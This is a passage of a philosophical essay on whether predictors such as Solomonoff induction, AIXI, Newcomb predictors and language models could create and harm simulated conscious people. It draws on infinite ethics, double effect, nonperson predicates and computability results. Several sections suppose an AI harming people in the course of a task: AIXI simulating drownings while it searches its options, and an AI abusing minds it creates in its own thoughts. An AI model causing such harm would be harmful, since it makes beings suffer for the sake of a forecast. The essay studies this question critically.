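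UDASSA copes better with large populations. Picking out one of 2^1,000 people takes about 1,000 bits, so each person counts for less as the population grows. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) uses similar individual weights. A mind in state a values another state b by how often it can expect b to occur in its own sequence of states, with each step weighted. If happiness is bounded and the step weights have a finite sum, the weighted total is also finite. But this measures what a mind can expect for itself. The person who switches on an inductor may never expect to be anyone inside it, but that doesn't justify disregarding the people inside. The general objection to weights also applies, since giving a mind a low weight doesn't make its pain less intense.

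### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom called a related problem "infinitarian paralysis". If the universe already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, adding or removing any finite amount seems to leave the total unchanged. A theory on which we should improve the total would then imply that nothing we do, including saving a life, is better than anything else.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, discuss this as a threat to the view that our effects on the far future matter most. They see reasonable prospects for solving the problem when our actions affect only a finite part of the universe, since many approaches then let us reason as if only that part existed. An inductor that runs for a year affects only a finite part. The rest of the universe may contain infinitely many toothaches, but we can judge the machine by the finite number it adds. An inductor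 that runs for ever would have infinite predictable effects, which Tarsney and Wilkinson say raise substantial unsolved problems.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) adds up infinite sums with hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite numbers. Each hyperreal corresponds to a sequence of ordinary numbers, and the value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal for its sequence of running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls its value ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly 2ω, so doubling everyone's happiness doubles the total.

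By this method, the second order in the table has a value of about ω/3, since the total rises by 1 with every three lives, and the third has a value of about −ω/3. The first is either 1 or 0, depending on an arbitrary choice in the construction about whether the odd or the even positions in a sequence count, and Ord would treat the answer as indeterminate. But if we add a toothache that counts as −1 to one of the lives, the total falls by exactly 1 whichever choice we make. So we can use the method to judge small changes to the machine, even when we can't use it to decide whether to switch the machine on.

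Ord can't see how to apply the method to a set of people in no particular order, and applying it to physical space requires a starting point that our universe doesn't seem to have. The inductor has a natural starting point, the moment someone switches it on. Counting forward in time from that moment also lets us use a simpler rule called the overtaking criterion. Under this rule, running the machine is worse than leaving it off if, from some moment onwards, its running total stays below zero. If the total keeps swinging between positive and negative, the criterion doesn't rank the two options. Ord cites proofs that any ranking which counts improvements as improvements, and is unaffected when a few positions trade places, either leaves some pairs unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, in which case nobody can write it down explicitly.

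Counting by time can also conflict with counting by people. Suppose each stage of the inductor's work starts ten times as many lives as the stage before, and everyone is miserable for their first stage and equally happy at every later one. The first stage has one miserable person, the second has ten miserable people and one happy one, and the third has 100 miserable people and eleven happy ones. The totals for these stages are −1, −9 and −89, and they keep getting worse, even though each person has only one bad stage followed by endless happiness. *Infinite utility* (2021) credits James Cain with showing in 1995 that the principle of improving every moment conflicts with the principle of improving every life.

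Many philosophers would give priority to the people. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Askell (2018) argues that any ranking of infinite worlds should respect the Pareto principle for people. Roughly, if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, then that world is better. This gives some guidance about how to design an inductor, since making one inhabitant's headache milder without affecting anyone else would be an improvement. But we can't use it to decide whether to switch the machine on, because a world in which it stays off doesn't contain the same people.

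The Pareto principle also conflicts with anonymity, the principle that it doesn't matter which person has which life. Pivato and Fleurbaey, in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, trace the main impossibility results in this area to this conflict. Suppose that infinitely many people are happy and infinitely many are miserable. By exchanging lives, we can make some of the miserable people happy without making any of the happy people miserable. The Pareto principle implies that this is better, while full anonymity implies that it is just as good, since the same kinds of lives exist in the same infinite numbers.

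Uncertainty makes matters worse. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of infinite aggregation*, describe a conflict between the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall and the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better. Someone deciding whether to run an inductor would want to rely on both, because they would be unsure what the programs contain and which minds are conscious. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) concludes that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals, we have to care about some of them more than others. Even a perfectly kind operator would then have to favour some inhabitants, or stop basing decisions only on what was best for each of them.

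Some theories also become fanatical: they rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite good. If the inductor's total were infinite, a one-in-a-trillion chance that its minds were conscious would be enough reason to devote all our resources to building one if the total were positive, or to preventing one if it were negative. Ord's best guess is that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand of us, so that we may sometimes choose an option that isn't the best. That would excuse us from building a machine full of happy people, but it gives less support to running one with victims in it, because such limits usually excuse people from helping others, not from avoiding harm.

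### Views that do not rest on totals

Kent observes that relatively few people are strict utilitarians, though many reason that way about some questions. The missing total may matter much less outside utilitarianism.

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would certainly live in constant agony, but not wrong to decline to have a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. In its strongest version, the happiness of possible people gives us no reason to create them, while their misery gives us a strong reason not to. On this version, the inductor's happy lives can't justify its miserable ones, so running it is wrong whatever order we add them in.

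But the strong version also seems to rule out having children. Any child might have a terrible life, and if possible happiness counts for nothing, nothing offsets that risk. Defenders can instead say that possible happiness can justify a risk of misery without creating a duty to have children. That fits ordinary opinion better, but then we again have to weigh happy lives against miserable ones, and the inductor contains infinitely many of both.

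Suffering-focused ethics gives priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some of its supporters think that no amount of happiness for some people can outweigh the extreme suffering of others. If we count only the suffering, every term is negative, so the sum falls without limit whatever order we add the terms in, and switching the machine on is clearly worse than leaving it off. Two inductors would still be hard to compare if both contained infinite suffering. One objection to this view is that it seems to imply that it would be better if the human race had no descendants, because some of them are bound to suffer terribly.

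It is also unclear whether running the machine wrongs anyone inside it. In Parfit's non-identity problem, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, which gives the child a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Her actual child has a life worth living and could not have had a better one, so it is hard to say how her decision wronged anyone. The inductor's inhabitants are in a similar position, because their programs determine their whole history and they would not have existed if nobody had run those programs. An inhabitant who lived through a famine but was glad to be alive couldn't reasonably wish that the machine had stayed off.

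Parfit thought that the girl still had a reason to wait, since the later child would have had a better life. That reason doesn't apply to the inductor, because it runs both the program with the famine and the program in which the rains came, rather than choosing between them. The non-identity problem also doesn't justify creating lives that are not worth living. A person whose whole existence is pain can object to having been created, even though they would otherwise not have existed.

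### Using people and foreseeing their pain

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. If a program simulates a typist and the inductor uses the output to predict the next keystroke, the typist's life is a means to the forecast. People in a program that produces no output contribute nothing to the forecast, so they are by-products. The Kantian objection therefore applies most clearly to the programs that make useful predictions, although most of the suffering might be in the others.

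The word "merely" also matters, because parents who have a child partly to get help on the farm don't treat the child merely as a means if they also love it and look after it. An operator could show some concern by keeping worlds running after they were no longer needed for the forecast. But stopping a famine in one of those worlds would change the computation, and if that changed the program's output, the machine would no longer be calculating M.

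Someone might reply that the operator doesn't intend any of the suffering. According to the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, we may sometimes cause a harm that we foresee but don't intend. The act must not be wrong in itself, the harm must not be our means to the good result, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that some people nearby will die, may meet these conditions, but a pilot who bombs the same people to frighten their government doesn't, because their deaths are the means of frightening it.

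Pain in a silent program looks like a foreseen side effect. The operator would get the same forecasts without it, and would leave it out if there were a reliable way to do so. Pain in a useful program is harder to classify. If the simulated typist burns a finger and types "ouch", the computation behind the pain helped to produce the forecast. Under computational functionalism, carrying out that computation is enough to produce the pain, so claiming to want only the computation is like claiming to want to cut off someone's head without wanting them to die.

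The condition about importance is probably the hardest for the operator to meet. Creating worlds full of torture to predict the next number in a puzzle would be outrageous, even if all the torture were a side effect. Predictions that cured diseases would be a better reason. Yudkowsky allowed that the value of the future might outweigh the deaths of a few trillion simulated people, but added that "the absolute weight of the sin would not be light". A literal inductor that ran for ever would have infinitely many victims, and probably no forecast could be important enough to justify that.

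An operator who never realises that there is life in the programs, like Schmidhuber's Great Programmer, has an excuse. The excuse lessens the operator's blame, but it doesn't make running the machine harmless. Anyone who has read Altair's post doesn't have this excuse.

### Is discarding a program killing?

Many philosophers think death is bad for us mainly because it deprives us of the rest of a life that would have been worth living. On this account, an inductor that stops a program at its first wrong bit harms every inhabitant who had a good future ahead. It does not harm those who had already died within their own world, and it leaves those who faced only more agony better off. The more miserable the inhabitants are, the less they have to lose, so the complaint about killing weakens as the complaint about suffering grows stronger.

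It is a weak defence for the operator to say that dropping a program only lets its inhabitants die, because the operator created them and made them depend on the machine. A parent who stops feeding a baby is similarly responsible for its death, even though hunger is the direct cause.

Running a literal inductor with unlimited time is easier to defend. The people in a dropped program have exact counterparts in its silent versions, whose lives continue because the machine never drops those versions. If Parfit was right that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, nobody in the dropped program has lost much. But if a person belongs to one particular run, the person in the dropped run is dead, and a counterpart's survival is no more comfort than an identical twin's. The defence also fails if somebody switches the machine off, because the silent versions may not have reached the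 point at which the program was dropped.

Pausing the program seems gentler than deleting it, since the inhabitants can't notice a pause that ends. But if the program is never resumed, they lose the same future they would lose if it were deleted. The only difference is that someone could still resume it, and that possibility is valuable if there is a real chance that someone will. An operator who stores people with no intention of running them again has done little better than delete them.

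An inductor's programs produce the same history every time they run, so the operator can recover the state of a deleted world from its code and the number of steps it had completed. For a 200-bit program stopped after 10^40 steps, that is about 333 bits. Even if that record were lost, a machine that lists all programs would reach the code again. Deletion is therefore reversible in a way that ordinary death isn't, although returning to the same point would mean repeating everything that happened before it, including all the pain. Whether this would bring back the same person or create a copy is an old question about personal identity.

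A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that shutting down a virtual universe is wrong in itself, and suggested that people may be only containers for what matters, such as happy feelings. On this view, deleting, storing and permanently pausing a program would be equally bad, and each would be bad only if the inhabitants' future would have been happy. But most of us think it is worse to kill a person and replace them with someone equally happy than to leave them alone. If that is right, it should also be right for people in programs.

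### Permissible or forbidden?

The best case for running the inductor could rest on a comparison with having children. We know that some of the children born next year will have dreadful lives, but we still think it is permissible to have children, because most will be glad to be alive, nobody intends the misery, and those with good lives have nothing to complain about. The inductor differs in scale, but we don't think that having children becomes wrong once a country is large enough. If the inductor's inhabitants fared about as well as we do, it would seem inconsistent to condemn its operator but not people who have children. A defender can add that nobody has found an acceptable way of comparing infinite populations on which running the machine is worse than not running it. The defender can also argue that the machine doesn't kill anyone if having a counterpart is enough for an inhabitant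 to survive.

The case against running the machine starts from the inhabitants with the worst lives. Parents take only a small risk that their child will be miserable, and they can comfort the child or call a doctor. But if some program computes a person who is tortured from birth to death, a literal inductor is certain to run it eventually, and nobody can help that person without departing from the method. Other people's happiness doesn't make up for this. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats different people's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, and the objection is as strong when there are infinitely many people. If the machine stays off, nobody has a complaint, because the happy people it would have created never exist.

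The case against running the inductor seems stronger. It doesn't depend on totalling happiness and suffering, so it isn't affected if infinite sums have no total, and the lack of a total doesn't make it permissible to torture people. It does assume that happiness for some can't make up for the worst suffering of others, at least when one agent knowingly creates both. Someone who rejects that assumption has to find a way to weigh infinitely many good lives against infinitely many bad ones before they can say that running the inductor is justified. The prohibition is also weaker if the operator could stop the machine early and had good evidence that the few minds it reached would have lives like ours, because running it would then be much more like having children.

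## From the ideal to other ideals and to real predictors

We can sort ten books by trying every possible order until one is right, which may take 3,628,800 attempts. We can also take each book in turn and insert it in its place, which takes at most 45 comparisons. John_Maxwell, a commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, found Solomonoff induction "cartoonishly wasteful" in the same way as the first method. If each attempted order somehow hurt somebody, the first method would be terrible and the second harmless, but nobody could tell from the sorted shelf which one we had used.

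Under functionalism, whether the moral argument transfers from the literal inductor to another system depends on which computations that system carries out. A system could match the inductor's forecasts exactly without running any minds, or run minds and still forecast badly.

Hertel (2024), in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, proves part of this, assuming that some computations are conscious and others aren't. Adding a short conscious routine to the start of any unconscious program leaves its answers unchanged but creates a mind each time it runs. Hertel leaves open whether every conscious program has an unconscious equivalent. If some don't, there may be forecasts that only a machine with minds in it could produce.

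### AIXI's search over futures

In AIXI, the ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns what the agent will observe. To choose an action, AIXI works out what each program would return for every sequence of actions it could take up to some future date. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences. If one of the programs simulates a village, a literal AIXI would compute the villagers' lives under every sequence, including any in which it floods the village and they drown. It would simulate those drownings even if it then decided against the flood.

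With unlimited time, AIXI's search over actions adds no new kinds of life to those in the literal inductor, because for every program and sequence of actions, the inductor's list also contains a longer program with those actions written in. AIXI runs some lives more often, but this makes things worse only if repeated runs matter morally.

A machine could also find the best action without examining every future. Chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that provably can't affect the choice of move. They choose moves as good as a full search to the same depth would, while examining far fewer positions.

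### The predictor in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, a predictor examines you and then sets out two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The contents are fixed before you choose.

The puzzle doesn't need a very good predictor. Someone who judges each choice by the money that usually goes with it should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that statistics alone could do much better than that. In Neal's example, the people of a town have either Norwegian or Italian ancestors. The predictor reaches 80 per cent accuracy from something like church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and predicting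 people this way would not create anyone.

To predict choices with 99.99 per cent accuracy, a predictor would have to handle people whose choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal thinks it could do this only by scanning their brains and simulating their thoughts along with the room they are in. If functionalism is true, the simulated participant is conscious and can't tell that they are simulated.

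Neal thinks this changes what you should do. If you are the real participant, you lose $1,000 by taking one box. If you are the simulated participant, taking one box puts $1 million in the real participant's box. If you are equally likely to be either and care about the real participant, taking one box gains $499,500 on average. The simulated participant receives none of this money and presumably stops existing soon after choosing. An unreliable predictor might run several simulations of each person and go with the majority, so one prediction could involve several such lives.

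Even then, the prediction could fail. Quantum physics prevents anyone from copying a brain's exact state, but Neal thinks it is probably possible in principle to simulate a conscious person quite similar to the participant. For some participants, the simulated person would still have a significant chance of choosing differently.

Neal's argument concerns predictors that are part of the physical world. Stipulating a predictor that is always right, without saying how, is the same kind of assumption as stipulating a halting oracle, and it implies nothing about whether anyone is inside the predictor.

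### A thousand years of thought

Some proposed goals for AI systems refer to what an idealised person would conclude. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano considers a system that rates outcomes by how good an idealised Yudkowsky would think they are after reflecting for a thousand years. If the system simulated the full thousand years for each plan, comparing a million plans would take a billion years of simulated life.

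Christiano points out that the idealised Yudkowsky would object to this, and that a system wouldn't need to understand him very well to realise it. A system pursuing the goal would therefore have a reason not to evaluate it literally. It could also often predict the conclusion without the thousand years of reflection. For example, we can be confident that no amount of reflection would persuade a decent person that torturing strangers for fun is fine.

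Hard questions are more worrying, and one of the hardest is which computations are people. Arbital warns that asking an AI what we would say about this after a thousand years is unusually likely to make it simulate people, so we would need to know which computations are people before we could safely ask.

### Does an atrocious method discredit the standard?

A comparison with medicine suggests that Solomonoff induction can still be a standard of good reasoning even if following it literally would be atrocious. One very accurate way to find the lethal dose of a drug would be to give different amounts to thousands of people. The harm this would do is no objection to judging estimates of lethal doses by their accuracy. We look for another accurate method, and if there isn't one, we settle for a less accurate estimate.

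Yudkowsky's main defence of the ideal also doesn't require anyone to run it. Like Shannon's procedure for perfect chess, the ideal can show what the task is even if it is never run.

But if the moral argument is right, the stronger claim that anyone with unlimited computing power ought to run Solomonoff induction is false. The owner of such a computer would have reason to look for another way to get the same predictions, or to accept less accurate ones.

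The objection applies more strongly to AIXI because AIXI is a standard for choosing actions, and running a computation is itself an action. AIXI is defined as computing outside the world it acts on, so any suffering its deliberation causes never affects its reward. We can still use AIXI to define which action would bring the most reward, but as an account of how an agent ought to behave, it ignores the suffering that the agent's own computation might cause.

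### Predictors that can be built

Hutter defined a time-limited version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run, given enough time. It chooses among programs of at most l bits, each of which proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. It first searches for proofs and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps and follows the one with the highest estimate.

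This is still a search through programs, so the worry applies here too if the limits are high enough. A human mind would be a good strategy for many tasks, and the machine might run a huge number of such minds before each action. With limits of 40 bits and a million steps, the machine would need up to about 10^18 steps per action, but no strategy would be likely to contain a sentient being.

Context tree weighting needs far less computation. It predicts the next bit from the last few bits, using stored counts of how often a 0 or a 1 has followed each recent pattern. A context tree is a rule for how many recent bits to use. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. There are 458,330 such trees that use at most five bits. The method takes a weighted average of all their forecasts, but it updates only six sets of counts for each new bit.

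So a predictor can average over an enormous list of hypotheses without working through them one at a time, but these hypotheses are very limited. A context tree that looks back five bits can't even learn to predict a 1 after every hundred 0s. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) notes that any reasonable approximation to Solomonoff induction has to cope with patterns that require a full-scale computer. Context trees fall far short of this, which is part of why they are harmless.

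A particle filter works more like the literal inductor. To locate a robot lost in a building, the filter might start with a thousand guesses about the robot's position, move each guess as the robot moves, and compare it with the sensor readings. It drops the guesses that fit badly and duplicates those that fit well. Each guess is only a few numbers, so dropping one harms nobody. If the filter were tracking a person and each guess were a complete simulated brain, the same procedure would delete some people and copy others. Whether a particle filter creates minds therefore depends on what it tracks and in how much detail.

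Neural networks can learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine, with limits on the programs' length, running time and output. The network saw the outputs one symbol at a time and learned to give a higher probability to whatever came next. They prove that, with unlimited data and a network able to represent the right forecasts, its forecasts would approach those of a rescaled M restricted to programs within the limits. Raising the limits would bring the forecasts closer to the ideal.

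The trained networks did quite well. Large Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, carried over what they had learned to other tasks. The largest networks also matched context tree weighting in a separate test on data for which that method is optimal.

Here the researchers run a random sample of programs rather than all of them, and only while preparing the data. If fair coin tosses chose the programs, a trillion samples would have a chance of about 2^−160 of including any particular 200-bit program. The sample could contain a mind only if programs containing minds were much more common than any particular 200-bit program, and the mind would have to appear before the time limit.

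After training, the network makes forecasts without running those programs. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes training as building a learning procedure into the network's computation. It also notes that limited capacity and imperfect training prevent real networks from reaching the ideal. The network might still learn to compute something like a mind if accurate prediction required it. That seems unlikely when the data come from short random programs, but more plausible when they come from people.

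### Modelling a spread of possible people

An efficient predictor might never simulate any particular person. Suppose a model uses ten yes-or-no facts about a driver, such as whether she slept well and whether she is late for work. These facts describe 1,024 possible drivers, and a wasteful program could simulate the morning of each one. If the ten facts are independent, the model can store ten probabilities instead and use them to estimate the chance that she will run a red light.

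Yudkowsky questioned whether this would keep minds out as early as *Nonperson Predicates*, where he wrote that it "would be very convenient if it were true" and asked how anyone could know it. Labelling part of a model as abstract doesn't stop it from interacting with the other parts, and the system they form might be sentient.

On Chalmers's account of implementation, the answer depends on how those parts interact. Ten independent probabilities have nothing like the organisation of a mind. But a model of how a widow's grief, memories and plans affect one another over an afternoon might have much of that organisation, even if it represents each of them as a range of possibilities and leaves open what she had for lunch. The model could then be a person without being the widow or anyone else who has ever lived.

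A rough forecast is therefore much less likely to create someone than a detailed prediction of a long conversation. But a predictor may still need to model minds in unexpected places. Arbital's example is reading the instructions on a toaster oven, which involves working out what their author was trying to say.

### Language models

Language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, so the worry about accurate models of people applies to them more directly than the worry about running every program. A system that continued a diary well enough might contain some model of the diarist.

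There is little evidence that current models contain anything like a simulated mind. According to Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), today's systems could matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories about morality or cognition are mistaken, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. Butlin and Lappas's 2025 warning against high confidence applies here too. These judgments come from applying theories to the systems, not from inspecting their internals.

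Conversation can't settle the question either. In 2022 a Google engineer became convinced after talking with the company's language model LaMDA that it was conscious, and he lost his job after saying so publicly. But Hertel's result about adding a conscious routine shows that two systems could say exactly the same things while only one was conscious.

It is also hard to say how many minds a language model would contain if it contained any. One model on one group of chips could provide a hundred different people with virtual friends, which Shiller counts as a hundred digital minds. Counting this way, Shiller forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. Shiller defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, so this isn't a forecast of conscious beings. Participants in simulations contribute heavily to the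 expected total because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of them.

### Screening programs before running them

If some computations are people, we would like to check whether a program is one before we run it. Yudkowsky proposed doing this with a nonperson predicate, a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. We can combine several such tests, because a program is safe to run if any one of them clears it.

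A useful nonperson predicate has to classify some complicated programs, including adequate models of human behaviour, as nonpersons. A predicate that always returns "don't know" is easy to write and never wrong, but it is useless because it doesn't rule out any programs.

Excluding programs would change the predictions, but perhaps not disastrously. The proof of Solomonoff's error bound requires only that the sum include the predictor it is compared with. A sum over only the cleared programs would no longer be M, but its total loss would exceed that of any predictor it still included by at most that predictor's length in bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that the system could still reason abstractly about the excluded programs without running them, though that reasoning would need checking too.

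### Why no test can be perfect

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "ouch". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given program stops. We would write a second program that runs the first with its output hidden and prints "ouch" if it stops. Testing the second program would tell us whether the first stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every property of programs' input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

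A perfect test for programs that behave like people is therefore impossible. But Hertel explains that the theorem doesn't apply directly to consciousness, because programs with the same outputs may differ in whether they are conscious. Changing "prints ouch" to "computes a toothache" doesn't quite work either, because the test might detect a mind in the original program even if that program never stopped and the toothache never began.

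Hertel proves that a perfect detector of conscious programs would itself have to be capable of consciousness. If it were not, we could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, stops if the result is "conscious", and computes a toothache if the result is "unconscious". The detector's result would then be wrong in either case.

We can probably also rule out perfect detectors that are themselves conscious, as Hertel conjectures. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 lets us write, for any program, an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. Suppose a machine tries one set of whole numbers after another and computes a conscious experience, such as a toothache, if it finds a solution. If the arithmetic itself creates no minds, we could use a perfect detector to find out whether the machine ever creates one, and so whether the original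 program stops. No algorithm can determine that for every program, even if the algorithm is conscious. The assumption about arithmetic seems reasonable, although one commenter on Arbital suspected that a large enough multiplication would create sentient life by accident.

### Cautious tests and their dangers

These proofs are about tests that must always give the right answer. A nonperson predicate can avoid the problem by answering "don't know". It could rule out personhood in a small context tree, or in any program that stops within a hundred steps or has only 20 bits of memory, without solving the halting problem.

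Larger programs are much harder to clear. Arbital gives the example of programs that simulate gravity. We can't safely clear all of them, because a sufficiently large system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer, and that computer could run a person. The same is true of any general-purpose kind of program.

A search for accurate models also makes the mistakes of an imperfect test more dangerous. Suppose a test for personhood misses only one in a million models that are people. If a system tries billions of models and keeps the most accurate one that passes, it may well end up with a person the test missed, because being a person makes that model accurate.

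Testing a program for consciousness might itself create a person. If we ask a program whether it feels conscious, we have to run it to get an answer. Hertel describes a test for whether a mind appears in a program's first n steps, assuming we know the physical laws governing consciousness. We simulate a computer running the program, in complete physical detail, and use those laws to check whether consciousness arises. This test is conscious whenever the program is. Hertel also proves that an unconscious detector can't always be right if it has to finish in even slightly fewer than n steps.

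A commenter on Arbital noticed that less direct methods are also risky, because a sophisticated test might create a person while analysing a harmless program. Using the test to check itself wouldn't solve this, because that check would need checking too. The regress stops if people can tell from the test's code that it is harmless, as they could with a limit on memory. It is much less clear that they could do so with a test sophisticated enough to certify realistic models of people as harmless.

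### Could a system learn what to avoid?

In an argument with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that a system can't work out which of its thoughts would be mindcrime without already committing some. Christiano asked him to consider the first AI able to predict reasonably well how Yudkowsky would answer questions such as "Might this computation be mindcrime?" The AI would only have to clear most useful computations and flag every dangerous one. Christiano found it implausible that such a system would do serious moral harm.

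Yudkowsky thought the task was nearly as hard as building an AI that fully shared our values. A system that learned to answer such questions by brute force might simulate trillions of versions of him. He said that even if he left it many hours of recorded opinions about consciousness, it might still fail to apply them correctly to computer programs. If it learned a slightly wrong definition of a person, its search for good models would tend to find models that were people but didn't meet the definition.

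Christiano replied that a system could avoid the worst cases with only a basic understanding. For example, it could treat running a computation to predict someone's behaviour as a warning sign. It could ask people about doubtful cases or leave those computations out, as long as the drawbacks weren't too great. Christiano also thought a well-designed system would choose what to think about in the same way as it chose what to do, rather than propose a thought and then submit it to a separate moral check.

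Christiano's proposal is easier to imagine now that language models can comment sensibly on whether a detailed brain simulation might be a person, without anyone first simulating a thousand years of philosophy. This is some evidence that a system can learn to give a rough warning before it learns a precise definition. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the computations near the boundary, and avoiding those computations could make predictions much worse if they include the best models of people.

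Another approach on Arbital is to build a limited AI that doesn't model other minds, except with a narrow class of models that we are fairly sure aren't sentient. It would predict people badly, but it might still be very useful for designing bridges or drugs.

### Penalising long running times

A predictor can also give slow programs less weight. Levin search adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit. A 200-bit program that takes 2^133 steps then counts as a 333-bit program.

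Schmidhuber's Speed Prior applies a similar penalty by giving less weight to output that appears in later phases of the FAST schedule. Everything after phase 20 adds less than a millionth to the total, and the first 20 phases take only about two million steps. A predictor that needed no greater accuracy could stop there, almost certainly long before any world had produced an inhabitant. As the data grows, the totals shrink, so the predictor has to run more phases to estimate them well.

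Yudkowsky objects that the penalty also applies to quantum physics. If ordinary computers need exponentially longer to simulate quantum systems, simulating a world with a million-qubit quantum computer might take about 2^1,000,000 steps, and the penalty would be about a million bits. He compares this to believing in laws of physics that need on the order of a million equations. In his view, anyone who doesn't think a world with such a computer is almost impossible before looking at the evidence should reject the penalty.

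This is a strong objection to the Speed Prior as an account of what to believe. It has less force against someone who uses the speed penalty only to limit what a machine runs. A fast program can still predict many small quantum experiments, and an engineer might accept worse forecasts about large ones to avoid simulating universes.

However, the penalty is a crude way to protect simulated people. It mainly penalises worlds that need a long history before anyone appears. A program that starts with a simplified adult mind and runs it for ten minutes might be fast enough to escape most of the penalty. Among equally accurate models of a person, the penalty would favour the fastest, which might still be sentient.

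### Regulating what happens inside a computer

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest very tentatively that the law may have to deal with mindcrime, in which an AI creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them. Protective regulations may therefore need to cover harms that occur entirely in an AI's private thoughts. They compare such regulations to the services that protect children from abuse at home. They also give the example of a digital actor playing a grieving character. The performance is acceptable if the actor is comfortable, but it would be wrong if the actor's "method acting" created an inner model of the character that really suffered.

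Monitoring private computers would threaten people's privacy. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. If the inspector's code were public, anyone could check how it worked. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that encryption may make some activities easier to hide.

The inspector would have to recognise a person in a running computation, so it would face all the difficulties of a nonperson predicate. Its one advantage would be that it could examine the computation as it happened, without running it again. Regulators could also set rules that don't depend on recognising minds, such as requiring a licence for detailed simulations of human brains. This requirement would cover a near-perfect Newcomb predictor, but it would miss a model that turned out to be a person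 even though nobody had intended to simulate a brain.
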